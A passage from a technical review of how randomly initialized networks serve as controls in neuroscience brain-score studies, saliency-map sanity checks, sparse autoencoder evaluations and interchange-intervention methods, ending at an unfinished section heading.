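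AlKhamissi and colleagues repeated the test of sentence length and position and found that these features explained only a small part of what SUMA predicted. SUMA's scores are also suspicious because its correlation of 0.44 on Blank2014 is 2.7 times the estimated noise ceiling. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that models exceed their ceilings and argue that the ceilings are too low, but information leaking between neighboring scans would also push scores above the ceilings. The trained models beat SUMA only on Tuckute2024, where each person saw the sentences in a different random order, so averaging over people removes most of the slow drift.

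Ware tried to explain the brain scores of untrained models by simple properties of words. Activations from an untrained GPT-2 predicted parts of speech and word frequencies, but less well in deeper layers. Their brain scores, however, rose with depth, which Ware found contradictory. This mismatch may be a side effect of how the data were split. Ware used the code of Schrimpf and colleagues, which splits the data randomly, and random splits can reverse the ranking of layers.

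Ware also summarizes a 2022 study by Pasquiou and colleagues that mapped where in the brain training improved the networks' predictions. For three untrained architectures, the 10% of voxels that each predicted best overlapped by 79%. These voxels overlapped by only 18% with those where training improved prediction most. Untrained networks thus seem to predict mainly a different part of the brain's response, rather than a weaker version of what trained networks predict.

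### Training on English and on code

If part of every brain score comes from the architecture and the stimuli, a positive score is weak evidence of what a model learned. Parra applied this reasoning to models trained on computer code, which also predict the brain's responses to language. One explanation is that these models learn abstract structure that code shares with English. Parra trained 25 small GPT-2 models, five on each of five collections of text: English children's stories, Python, C, assembly language and machine code written out as text. All used the same tokenizer and training procedure, and three random networks served as the baseline.

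The table gives the correlation with brain data averaged over all twelve layers, which avoids choosing a favorable layer after seeing the results. Pereira-243 is one of the two experiments in Pereira2018.

| Benchmark | Random | Code | English | English minus random | English minus code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira-243 | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.122 | +0.057 | +0.053 |
| Tuckute2024 | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.325 | +0.051 | +0.059 |
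| Blank2014 | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.054 | +0.014 | +0.005 |
| Fedorenko2016 | 0.175 | 0.170 | 0.170 | −0.004 | 0.000 |

Models trained on English scored higher than models trained on code on the first two benchmarks (corrected p < 0.001), while the code models stayed close to the random networks. A code model's score of 0.266 on Tuckute2024 doesn't by itself indicate shared structure, since a random network scores 0.274. If abstract structure learned from code explained the scores, models trained on higher-level code should have done better than those trained on lower-level code, but no benchmark showed the full ranking from Python down to machine code.

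English training also gave no benefit on Fedorenko2016. Feghhi and colleagues had found that the position of a word in its sentence explains all of an untrained model's score there and most of a trained one's. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that untrained models do well on it even when they receive random tokens instead of the original sentence. The dataset is probably a poor test of what a model has learned about language.

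Every sentence in Tuckute2024 has six words and stands alone, so sentence length and position can't explain the random networks' high score on it. The number of tokens still varies because the tokenizer splits rare words, and a random network's activations for the last token depend on how many tokens came before it. The activations may therefore roughly reflect how rare the words are, which would fit AlKhamissi and colleagues' results with different tokenizers.

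On Pereira-243, the English models beat the random networks by slightly more than they beat the code models, but only the difference from the code models was significant after correction for the twelve comparisons. This is because there were only three random networks. Even complete separation between them and the five English models would occur by chance with probability 2 in 56, or 0.036. With seven random networks, the probability would have been 2 in 792, or 0.0025, low enough to remain significant after the correction.

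Parra also tried to find out what the English models had learned. He or she replaced every noun, verb and other content word in the stories with its own made-up word, and the score on Pereira-243 stayed about the same (0.115, compared with 0.107 for the original stories). The models therefore didn't need to have seen the words in the test sentences. The made-up words still occurred in the same combinations as the originals, and these patterns may be enough to produce the score.

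Parra also retrained only the token embeddings of one model from each type of code. Training them on English raised the average score by 0.028, while the same amount of further training on code raised it by 0.002. Some of the benefit of English therefore comes from the embeddings, which are the network's input. The comparison between types of code is less certain, because the models went through the Python files almost seven times but saw only about a third of the assembly code.

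### Recordings from people watching films

*Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks* (Subramaniam, Conwell and colleagues, 2024) reports a much clearer effect of training. Seven patients with epilepsy, aged 4 to 19, watched feature films while electrodes inside their brains recorded activity. The researchers used 14 networks that process images, text or both, each in a trained and a randomly initialized version, to predict this activity around spoken words and scene cuts. They tested the predictions on continuous stretches of film held out from fitting, which limits leakage between neighboring moments.

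Trained networks predicted the brain's responses better than random ones on all 278 electrodes that allowed a comparison, by an average of 0.107 in correlation. On another 120 electrodes, no random network gave enough reliable predictions for a comparison, so a trained network counted as the better one. Every trained network also outperformed its own random version on average.

The result on all 278 electrodes is weaker than it sounds, because the electrodes come from only seven people and those in the same brain don't provide independent evidence. The comparison also pools image and language networks, so at some electrodes the trained network may have done better by recognizing what was on the screen rather than what the characters were saying.

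## Randomization tests of saliency maps

Researchers also use untrained networks to check the methods that are supposed to explain trained ones. A saliency map shows how much each pixel of an image matters to a network's output. It might reveal whether a network recognizes a bird by its feathers or by the branch it sits on. If a method produces the same map for the trained network and for a copy with random weights, the map can't show what the network learned.

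### How a saliency map depends on the weights

The simplest map is the gradient. For an image x, the network gives each class a score S(x), and the map's value for pixel i is

E_i = ∂S(x)/∂x_i

A gradient map shows, for each pixel, how fast the class score rises as the pixel gets brighter. For a network with two input pixels and the score 3x₁ − 2x₂, the gradient map is (3, −2). Replacing the learned weights with random weights of −1 and 0.5 changes the map to (−1, 0.5).

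Some methods multiply the gradient by the image, which makes the effect of the weights harder to see. If the first pixel has a brightness of 10 and the second 0.1, the products are (30, −0.2) with the learned weights and (−10, 0.05) with the random ones. The signs flip, but the first pixel dominates both maps because it is bright. Integrated gradients, a popular method, has the same problem. It averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image, usually a black one, to the actual image, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images.

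### The model randomization test

The test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* destroys the learned weights step by step:

1. Compute the map for an image with the trained network.
2. Give the output layer new random weights and compute the map again for the same image and class.
3. Randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights are left.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

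Adebayo and colleagues did this in 17 stages for Inception v3, a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and also tested small networks trained on images of digits and clothing. In another version, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others unchanged.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" used several measures of similarity. Rank correlation compares how two maps rank pixels by importance, using either signed or absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of the two maps by their average, variation and pattern. The last measure is the correlation between summaries of the edge directions in each map.

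| Method | How it makes the map | Result of top-down randomization |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Takes the derivative of the class score for each pixel | Map changes |
| SmoothGrad | Averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of the image | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Adds up the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their average gradients, and keeps positive values | Map changes |
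| Gradient × input | Multiplies the gradient by the image | Signs change, outline stays |
| Integrated gradients | Averages gradients along a path and multiplies by the difference from the baseline | Signs change, outline stays |
| Guided Backprop | Computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back | Map hardly changes |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies GradCAM by Guided Backprop | Map hardly changes |

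For integrated gradients and gradient × input, the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the map after several more stages of randomization. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) adds that SmoothGrad's maps come to resemble the output of a noisy edge detector rather than pure noise.

Adebayo and colleagues at first reported that Guided Backprop was completely unaffected by the weights. A correction in the code repository for *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* withdraws this claim. Randomizing the lower layers does distort the map, although the map from a fully random network still looks a lot like the input image.

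### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. Its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps, especially those from Guided Backprop. Edges often lie on the object that the network is supposed to recognize, so a viewer can easily mistake the edges for an explanation.

Adebayo and colleagues used a very small network to show how random weights can produce edges in a saliency map. The network applies one random filter of 3 by 3 weights at every position, passes the results through ReLU units and adds them up. The gradient for a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active units. In an evenly bright area, the nine units around a pixel are either all active or all inactive, so every pixel there gets the same value. At an edge, only some of the nine may be active, which gives a different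 value. The filter's weights determine which edges stand out, but almost any random filter will produce a map with some visible edges.

### The label randomization test

In their other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. They then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the real labels.

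This comparison tests something different from the model randomization test, because a map that changes whenever the weights change might still reveal nothing about how images relate to their labels. Gradient, SmoothGrad and GradCAM maps changed substantially. Guided Backprop still gave positive importance to most of the digit, and integrated gradients still showed its shape, so someone could have mistaken either map for a sensible explanation of a network that had learned nothing general about digits.

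### Signs, black pixels and multiplication by the input

Preprocessing alone can make a saliency map fail a randomization test. *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018) examined an earlier form of the test from *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). In that earlier test, integrated gradients for handwritten digits kept a rank correlation of nearly 1 no matter how many layers were random.

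Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black. With a black baseline, integrated gradients assigns these pixels exactly zero, whatever the network's weights. In absolute value, they therefore tie for the lowest rank in the maps from both the trained and the randomized network. Two maps that are zero at the same 80% of pixels and otherwise unrelated have a rank correlation of about 0.98.

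When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4. Multiplying the images by two unrelated sets of random numbers gave a correlation of 0.42, so the remaining correlation comes from the images themselves. When they kept the signs, the correlation dropped to zero.

This is a better defense of the numbers that integrated gradients produces than of the pictures. Many people view the maps without the signs of the values, and those maps still show the shape of the input. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) removed the multiplication by the input. On Inception v3, this roughly halved the SSIM between the original map and the maps after randomization, which soon looked random.

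The multiplication mattered much less for text. When Kokhlikyan and colleagues randomized a BERT model that classified film reviews, the maps became dissimilar with or without it. Researchers add up hundreds of values to get each word's importance score, and positive and negative contributions tend to cancel. The experiments used only about ten examples of each kind, but they suggest that a method's result on photographs may not carry over to language models.

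### What top-down randomization leaves in place

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) found that an occlusion test ranks saliency methods in nearly the opposite order to the randomization test. In an occlusion test, the researcher blurs the patches that a map rates as most important and records how quickly the class score falls. On three architectures, Guided Backprop clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. So did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the inputs of each unit.

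They argue that a faithful map should change only partly when the top layers are randomized, because the lower layers are still trained. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake behind a fish, no layer above them can, so the lake should stay blank in the map.

Strongly activated regions also tend to keep their influence when the weights are randomized. Suppose two groups of units, equal in size, feed into another unit through new Gaussian weights, and every activation in the strong group is at least five times as large as any in the weak group. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's total has at most about a 6% chance of being larger. A map that follows the activations will therefore keep highlighting the same regions.

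Residual connections preserve even more, because they carry activations past the randomized weights. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer near the end of a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes stayed correlated with the original scores. The LRP map barely changed, as it should if the network was still computing much the same thing.

That defense is weaker when the whole top of the network is random. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) found that randomizing just the output layer reduced accuracy on ImageNet to chance, about 0.1%. The score for "fish" is then a random mixture of features. The map for that score may still fall mostly on the fish, but it should distribute importance within the fish differently from the original map.

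Some methods can't show this difference. One version of LRP multiplies the signal by a matrix without negative entries at each layer on the way back, and repeated multiplication of this kind makes the proportions of different signals alike. For example, applying the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1) four times turns (1, 0) into (34, 21) and (0, 1) into (21, 13). In both results, the first entry is about 1.62 times the second. In a deep network, the map's proportions may then hardly depend on the top layers, or even on the class being explained. Such a map could still do well in an occlusion test on a photograph of a single object by marking the object.

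### Why noisy maps score well

The similarity measure favors some methods for reasons unrelated to the weights. For two map patches A and B, SSIM includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance between the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. For unrelated noise the covariance is about zero, so the score is close to zero too. In this test a low similarity counts as success, and a method that fills its maps with noise would get a nearly perfect result.

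Gradients in deep ReLU networks vary so erratically from pixel to pixel that they resemble noise. Binder and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell how much of a gradient map's good score comes from its dependence on the weights and how much from its noise. Recomputing the map on the unchanged network wouldn't help, because the gradient is the same every time. They still accept that a map should respond to changes in the weights, but recommend using the test only to check whether it responds at all, not to rank methods.

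### Images with more than one object

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blame the choice of images. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture. A correct map for the trained network should highlight the digit, but a correct map for a random network might too, because nothing else in the picture could affect its output. Similar maps are therefore weak evidence about the method. ImageNet photographs often have the same problem because they show one object in the center.

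They therefore made tasks in which the trained network has to use only part of what is visible:

- For half of the digit images, they deleted the bottom half of the digit and trained a network to recognize which images were incomplete.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit image, and trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit.
- They put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet-18 to name the one that belonged to a certain group of five classes.

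In the task with paired photographs, the plain gradient and Guided Backprop both highlighted only the relevant photograph when applied to the trained network, but highlighted both photographs when applied to a random network. Both methods also gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks in the digit tasks.

Yona and Greenfeld support this with example maps rather than similarity scores. The examples show that Guided Backprop depends on the weights, which agrees with the correction to the original paper. They don't show that its maps are accurate on ordinary photographs. But with the paired photographs, unlike in the original test, the researchers know which half of the picture a correct map should highlight.

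### Revised randomization tests

Hedström and colleagues tried three changes to the test. The simplest was to randomize from the bottom up, which destroys the trained features that top-down randomization leaves intact. With this change, all the methods they compared did better, and the differences between them shrank. The maps from Guided Backprop and the version of LRP with non-negative matrices had hardly changed under top-down randomization, but changed much more under bottom-up randomization.

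To reduce the effect of noise, they also averaged each method's maps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them. The gradient-based methods did worse after this smoothing, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument, while Guided Backprop hardly changed. But the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods fell only from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise that averaging removes therefore explains only about a tenth of the gap.

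The remaining version compares the trained network only with a fully random one and doesn't measure similarity at all. It sorts the values of a map into 100 bins and computes their entropy ξ, which is high when the values are spread evenly over many bins. The score is

(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

An increase in entropy from 2.0 to 2.5 gives a score of 0.25. The reasoning is that a random network's output is less informative, so a faithful saliency map of that network should be more disordered. By this score, Guided Backprop ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original result, and no method was consistently best across datasets.

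Entropy ignores where the values are in a map. If the important pixels moved from the bird to the sky and the values stayed the same, the score would be zero even though the map had changed completely. In some settings, maps of random numbers also ranked above GradCAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP.

Hedström and colleagues then checked how reliable each test was. A reliable test should give similar results after small disturbances to the images or the network, and different results after large ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the original test scored 0.52 to 0.69, the smoothed test 0.53 to 0.69, and the entropy test 0.55 to 0.74. Each revised test scored higher than the original in 12 of 16 settings, but often by less than the variation between runs.

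### Passing the test without explaining anything

Every method that Hedström and colleagues tried produced at least somewhat different maps when the weights were randomized, so all of them passed the yes-or-no version of the test that Binder and colleagues recommend. A method that failed would be useless for explaining what a network learned, because it would give the same map for a network that had learned nothing. A map that stays the same when only some layers are randomized is weaker evidence against a method, because those layers may not have mattered much for the output.

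A saliency method can pass the original test even if its maps contain no information about which pixels matter. For example, a program could seed a random number generator with the network's weights and fill the map with the results. Any change to the weights would give a completely different map, so the program would get a nearly perfect score. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, made a similar point in 2018, describing the tests as potentially useful initial checks and not an ultimate measure of quality. The same caution applies to sparse autoencoders, which researchers have also tested on random networks.

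To show that a map is faithful, researchers need evidence about which pixels the network relies on. Occlusion tests provide some, but blurred photographs are unlike the network's training images, and the results can depend on how a patch is covered. Tasks like the paired photographs avoid these problems because the correct region is known in advance, though a method that works on an espresso next to a baboon may still fail on an ordinary photograph.

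## Tests of sparse autoencoders and circuit methods on random networks

Researchers often study language models with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which break activations into parts that people can label. Other methods alter activations to test a hypothesis about the algorithm a network runs. Both approaches have produced convincing results on networks that had learned nothing.

### Training and scoring a sparse autoencoder

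Single units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the network represents more features than it has units, by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. The directions overlap, but the features interfere little with each other as long as only a few are active at once.

An SAE tries to recover these directions. For an activation vector x it computes

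z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The vector z has one entry per latent and is usually 16 to 64 times as long as x. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent, so x̂ is a weighted sum of the directions of the active latents, plus a constant. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x̂. To keep most latents at zero, researchers either add a penalty on the size of z or choose an f that keeps only the k largest entries.

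Nobody can label tens of thousands of latents by hand, so researchers have a language model do it:

1. Collect the passages of text on which the latent is most active.
2. Show them to the language model and ask for a short description of what activates the latent.
3. Give a language model the description and more passages with some tokens marked. In half of the cases, say, the marks are on tokens that activated the latent, and in the others they are not.
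4. Ask which passages have the correct marks, and score the answers.

This version of the test is called fuzzing. The score is the probability that the language model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so random guessing gives 0.5. In an older method, the language model predicts the latent's activation on every token, which takes much more compute.

### Latents in random language models

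Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on five Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the layer had dimensions, with 32 active at a time, and was trained on 100 million tokens. For every SAE, they scored 100 randomly chosen latents with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They repeated this with each model's initial weights and with two re-randomized versions matched in scale, one of which kept the trained embedding and unembedding matrices. The control was the trained model with random noise as its input.

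In the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest model, the randomized versions scored lower than the trained one, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. In many cases, the SAEs also reconstructed the random models' activations about as well as the trained model's. Repeating some of the experiments with a billion tokens, or with other numbers of latents, gave similar results.

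The interpretability score was also insensitive to the SAE's quality. On the billion-parameter model, Heap and colleagues trained an SAE with only twice as many latents as dimensions and four active at a time. It reconstructed the activations much less accurately than the standard SAE, but its latents got similar scores.

Another common measure is how much worse the model predicts text when its activations are replaced with the SAE's reconstructions. This can't be compared with an untrained baseline, because a random model predicts text very badly with either set of activations.

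### Latents that respond to a single token

Heap and colleagues' examples suggest why the random models did so well. One latent in a re-randomized model responded to the token "Stark" in "Starkville", in the company name "Stark Raving Solutions" and in "Tony Stark". Another responded to "Christian" both in "Hans Christian Andersen" and in a sentence about Christian leaders. These latents respond to a string of letters regardless of its meaning. The language model nevertheless described the "Stark" latent as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

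One objection to the paper is that single-token latents are the easiest kind to explain, because a description that just names the token lets a language model predict nearly every activation. On this view, the tie in scores reflects a weakness of the scoring method, and SAEs may still find much more in a trained model than in a random one. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule this out.

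To measure how far a latent depends on single tokens, they took its most activating passages and computed the share p_t of its total activation that fell on each token t. The entropy of these shares is

H = −Σ_t p_t log p_t

A latent that activates only on the token "papers" has an entropy of zero, while one whose activation is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

Entropy distinguished the trained models, where it rose with depth, from the randomized ones. But the control had high entropy throughout, so high entropy alone does not indicate an abstract concept.

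Entropy and interpretability scores are more informative together. In the randomized versions of the largest model, latents with higher entropy tended to get lower interpretability scores. The trained model also had latents that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. Averaging over all latents hides this group, which is the one researchers who use SAEs usually care about.

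Two earlier studies had found clearer differences. Bricken and colleagues (2023) trained an SAE on a one-layer transformer with random weights, and Heap and colleagues report that interpretability scores clearly distinguished it from the trained version. Many of the random model's latents each responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts, such as computer code, and Bricken and colleagues couldn't find sensible descriptions for them. This result is consistent with the larger gap in the smallest Pythia model.

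The other study, by Karvonen and colleagues (2024), found that SAEs extracted meaningful structure considerably better from transformers trained on chess games than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because a rare word often corresponds to a rare concept, so a latent that detects the word looks meaningful. A list of chess moves has no word for a fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. To detect one, the network must first compute the position from the moves, as it must to determine the color of the discs in Othello.

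### Why random activations can look sparse

Random layers may simply preserve sparse structure that is already in their input. Suppose an activation is x = Dz, where the columns of D are feature directions and z has only a few nonzero entries. A random weight matrix W turns it into

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but z hasn't, so an SAE can still look for the same few active features. The nonlinear units complicate this argument, but they don't necessarily destroy the structure.

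Random layers may also create sparse structure. Heap and colleagues made artificial data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time, and passed it through a small random network. They did the same with Gaussian noise, which had no such features. Before the random network, SAEs could describe the artificial data with much sparser latents than they could the noise. Afterward, they could describe the noise almost as sparsely as the artificial data. Trained word vectors also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through a random network.

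This experiment used a small feedforward network and doesn't establish which effect matters more in a random transformer. But it does show that an SAE's ability to reconstruct activations from a few latents is weak evidence that the network uses those latents as features.

### Random dictionaries on a trained network

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomizes the SAE but uses trained language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. It therefore tests whether good scores on the usual measures require a learned dictionary, and its results can't show whether they require a trained language model.

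Korznikov and colleagues built three kinds of partly random SAE. In the first, the decoder's directions stay at their random starting values while the encoder learns when to activate each latent. In the second, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. In the third, the encoder's weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

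The table gives results for sparse autoencoders with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma, which has 2,304 dimensions. The probe uses only the single latent that best separates examples with and without a concept. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing test swaps latent values between two subjects to change one fact and leave others alone. After a successful edit, the model might say that Paris is in Japan but still say that people in Paris speak French.

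| Dictionary | Explained variance | Single-latent probe | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions within 0.80 of random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Directions within 0.90 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| Directions within 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

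The dictionary with a limit of 0.80 also scored nearly as high as the trained one on automatic interpretability (0.88 versus 0.90). With a random encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, which is too strong. Across the models and layers, with three seeds each, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for the probe and 20 of 30 for editing. No single baseline comes closest on every measure, and the best baseline probe result, 0.692, comes from fixed directions drawn to match the covariance of real activations. The probe results are still troubling, because with 73,728 latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept, and picking the best one favors larger dictionaries.

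The baseline with the best editing score is also the least random. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within 0.8 of any starting direction. But a latent doesn't need to point exactly at a feature to be useful. A direction w that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its start w₀ can have the form

w = 0.8 w₀ + 0.6 u

where u is any unit vector at right angles to w₀. By choosing u well, training can give w a similarity of about 0.6 with any feature. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The limit of 0.80 therefore leaves plenty of room to learn, and the editing score falls as the limit gets stricter.

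At a later layer of Gemma, all the editing scores are between 0.49 and 0.51. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and at preserving the others, so an edit that did nothing would get about 0.5. The dictionaries probably score alike at this layer because they all failed.

The study also tested SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. Because the true features are known, this test is better evidence than the baselines that accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features.

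### Smooth concepts in physics networks

*PhysSAE* trained SAEs on networks that solve equations from physics. Each network takes a position and a time and outputs a quantity such as temperature, and training penalizes outputs that violate the equation. The researchers looked for latents that follow physical quantities, which they calculated independently of the network's output.

Shuffled labels were too easy a null to beat here because the temperature and the activations of most latents both change gradually along the rod. Two smooth quantities can correlate by accident, as unrelated trends over time often do. Shuffling the temperatures among positions destroys their smoothness, so almost any smooth latent will correlate better with the real temperatures than with the shuffled ones.

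The researchers therefore ran the same analysis on each network and on a group of null networks. The group had five untrained networks plus 15 trained on other equations, or 18 for equations added later. A result had to exceed the group's 95th percentile. This threshold is harder to exceed than one based on untrained networks alone, at least for any structure that solutions to different equations share. The pooled comparison also doesn't show how the untrained networks would have worked as a baseline on their own.

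The best latent beat the null for 13 of the 25 quantities in the first set, and a linear probe on the whole layer beat it for 16. No latent beat the null for the simple heat equation. The network had solved that equation with an error of 0.1%, but the solution was so smooth that probes could read it from any network. The table gives the share of variation that linear probes explained.

| Equation and quantity | Trained on this equation | Null networks, 95th percentile |
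|---|---|---|
| Burgers, steepness | 0.850 | 0.425 |
| Burgers, diffusion term | 0.657 | 0.072 |
| Burgers with another starting shape, diffusion term | 0.991 | 0.149 |
| Korteweg–de Vries, steepness | 0.994 | 0.997 |
| Burgers with a sharper wave, steepness | 0.537 | 0.815 |

Burgers' equation describes a wave that steepens until diffusion stops it from steepening further. The diffusion term depends on the wave's curvature, so a network must compute the curvature to satisfy the equation. Networks trained on anything else have no particular need to represent it. In the fourth row, the trained network's score is almost perfect but no higher than the null. In the last row, the trained network had solved its equation poorly, and the null networks scored higher.

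The third row comes from a test whose predictions the researchers recorded before training the networks. On three new equations, 23 of the 24 predictions were correct. The diffusion terms provide the best evidence, because a formula based on position, time and the network's output explained only 36% to 70% of their variation, while probes on the hidden layer explained about 99%. For the other terms, such a formula explained 81% to 96%, so much of the probes' success there could come from the output.

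Single latents showed the same pattern less clearly. In the new Burgers problem, the best latent's correlation with the diffusion term was 0.682, compared with 0.520 for the null. Retraining an SAE from another seed gave quite different directions, with an average similarity of about 0.27 after matching, compared with 0.255 for two random dictionaries. The latents' activation patterns were much more repeatable, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.86 between best matches. Latents can therefore activate consistently across seeds even when their directions are barely more similar than random ones, at least in these networks, whose activations vary along only a few effective dimensions.

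### Interchange interventions

Causal methods try to show that a network uses a piece of information, by changing the information and watching the output. Suppose a network sees four items and has to answer whether the first two match if and only if the last two match. A researcher might guess that it first checks the left pair, then the right pair, and then compares the results. An interchange intervention tests this guess:

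1. Run the network on a base input in which both pairs match, so the correct answer is yes.
2. Run it on a second input in which the left pair doesn't match.
3. Take the part of the hidden activations that supposedly records whether the left pair matches, and copy it from the second run into the first.
4. Let the remaining layers finish. If the guess is right, the answer should change to no.

The share of such swaps that give the answer the algorithm predicts is the interchange intervention accuracy.

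A network may spread the information over many units, so researchers usually transform the activations with an invertible function, the alignment map. They then swap some of the resulting coordinates, rather than single units, and transform back. In distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced, the map is a rotation. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make the swaps work, while the network's weights stay frozen.

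### Flexible maps fit random networks

The definition does not require the map to be a rotation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used an invertible neural network instead. With this map, swaps worked in more than 80% of cases on a small network for the task with two pairs, before that network had been trained.

They also used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The hypothesized algorithm checks the order in which the names repeat. With a flexible map, accuracy reached 100% in randomly initialized models of every size. The two smallest models never learned the task, and by this measure they carried out the algorithm less well after training than with random weights.

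This is possible because a random layer preserves nearly all the information about its input. A flexible map can compute from the activations which names appeared and in what order, then convert the swapped coordinates into activations that make the frozen upper layers output the right name. The map has learned the task, and the network contributes little more than information about the input and a way to output the answer. Powerful probes raise a similar problem, although they only read the activations and don't change them as the map does.

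Sutter and colleagues prove that an unrestricted map can align any network with any algorithm for the task the network solves. The theorem assumes that there are countably many possible inputs, that every layer gives different inputs different activations, that each layer can still lead to every output, and that the network has enough units. It also assumes that the network already solves the task, which a random network doesn't, so the results for random networks rest on the experiments. The proof shows only that a suitable map exists, and a researcher might not be able to learn it from limited data.

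### Restricting the map

Simpler maps give higher accuracy on trained models than on untrained ones. Sutter and colleagues followed the 410-million-parameter model through training, and it began to learn the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer map was nearly perfectly accurate from the start of training, while maps with one or two layers reached perfect accuracy only later. The accuracy of linear maps roughly tracked the model's own improvement and came close to perfect only when the model was fully trained.

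The difference between trained and random networks thus depends on how flexible a map the researcher allows, and there is no agreed rule for choosing. A researcher who expects the network to store information linearly has a reason to use rotations, but rotations will miss real structure if that expectation is wrong. Linear maps can also mislead, since in the experiments they sometimes achieved higher accuracy than the model itself.

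The blog post *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* applies the untrained control to a well-known result of Geiger and colleagues. They fine-tuned BERT on sentences in which negation reverses the direction of implication. For example, "a dog barked" implies "an animal barked", but "no animal barked" implies "no dog barked". They reported that the fine-tuned model represents the negation and the relation between the two words separately. With rotations of BERT's 768 dimensions, accuracy was 0.87 to 0.95 in three runs on the trained model. On a random BERT, it was 0.36 to 0.39, depending on how many coordinates the researcher swapped.

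The random scores are below the 0.5 that guessing would give. The random model scored 0.333 on the task itself, which is the average F1 score of a classifier that always gives the same answer to a balanced yes-or-no question. If the post scored the swaps in the same way, the swaps may hardly have changed the random BERT's output. A network with a nearly constant output is easy to beat, so a random network with more varied outputs would be a harder test.

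The post includes two other controls. On the trained model, accuracy fell to about 0.5 when the researcher shuffled the predicted answers or replaced the algorithm's variables with random ones, so a rotation couldn't fit arbitrary answers or variables. The researcher also randomized the layers from the top down, as in the saliency tests. Randomizing the output layer barely changed accuracy (0.947 instead of 0.952), but randomizing the next layer as well reduced it to 0.68, and randomizing more layers lowered it further, to the level of the random model.

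The restriction to rotations is weaker in wider networks. *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* reports that when Geiger and colleagues tested random networks on the task with two pairs, accuracy was near chance in small networks but rose to 0.64 when the hidden layer was 256 times as wide as the input. This is much as the theory of random features would predict. A random control therefore needs the same width as the trained network.

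Researchers can also restrict the map by testing it on new material. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible map failed, as it would if it had merely memorized how to handle certain names. Researchers would need to apply this test to both trained and random networks to find out whether it separates them.

### Many circuits in one network

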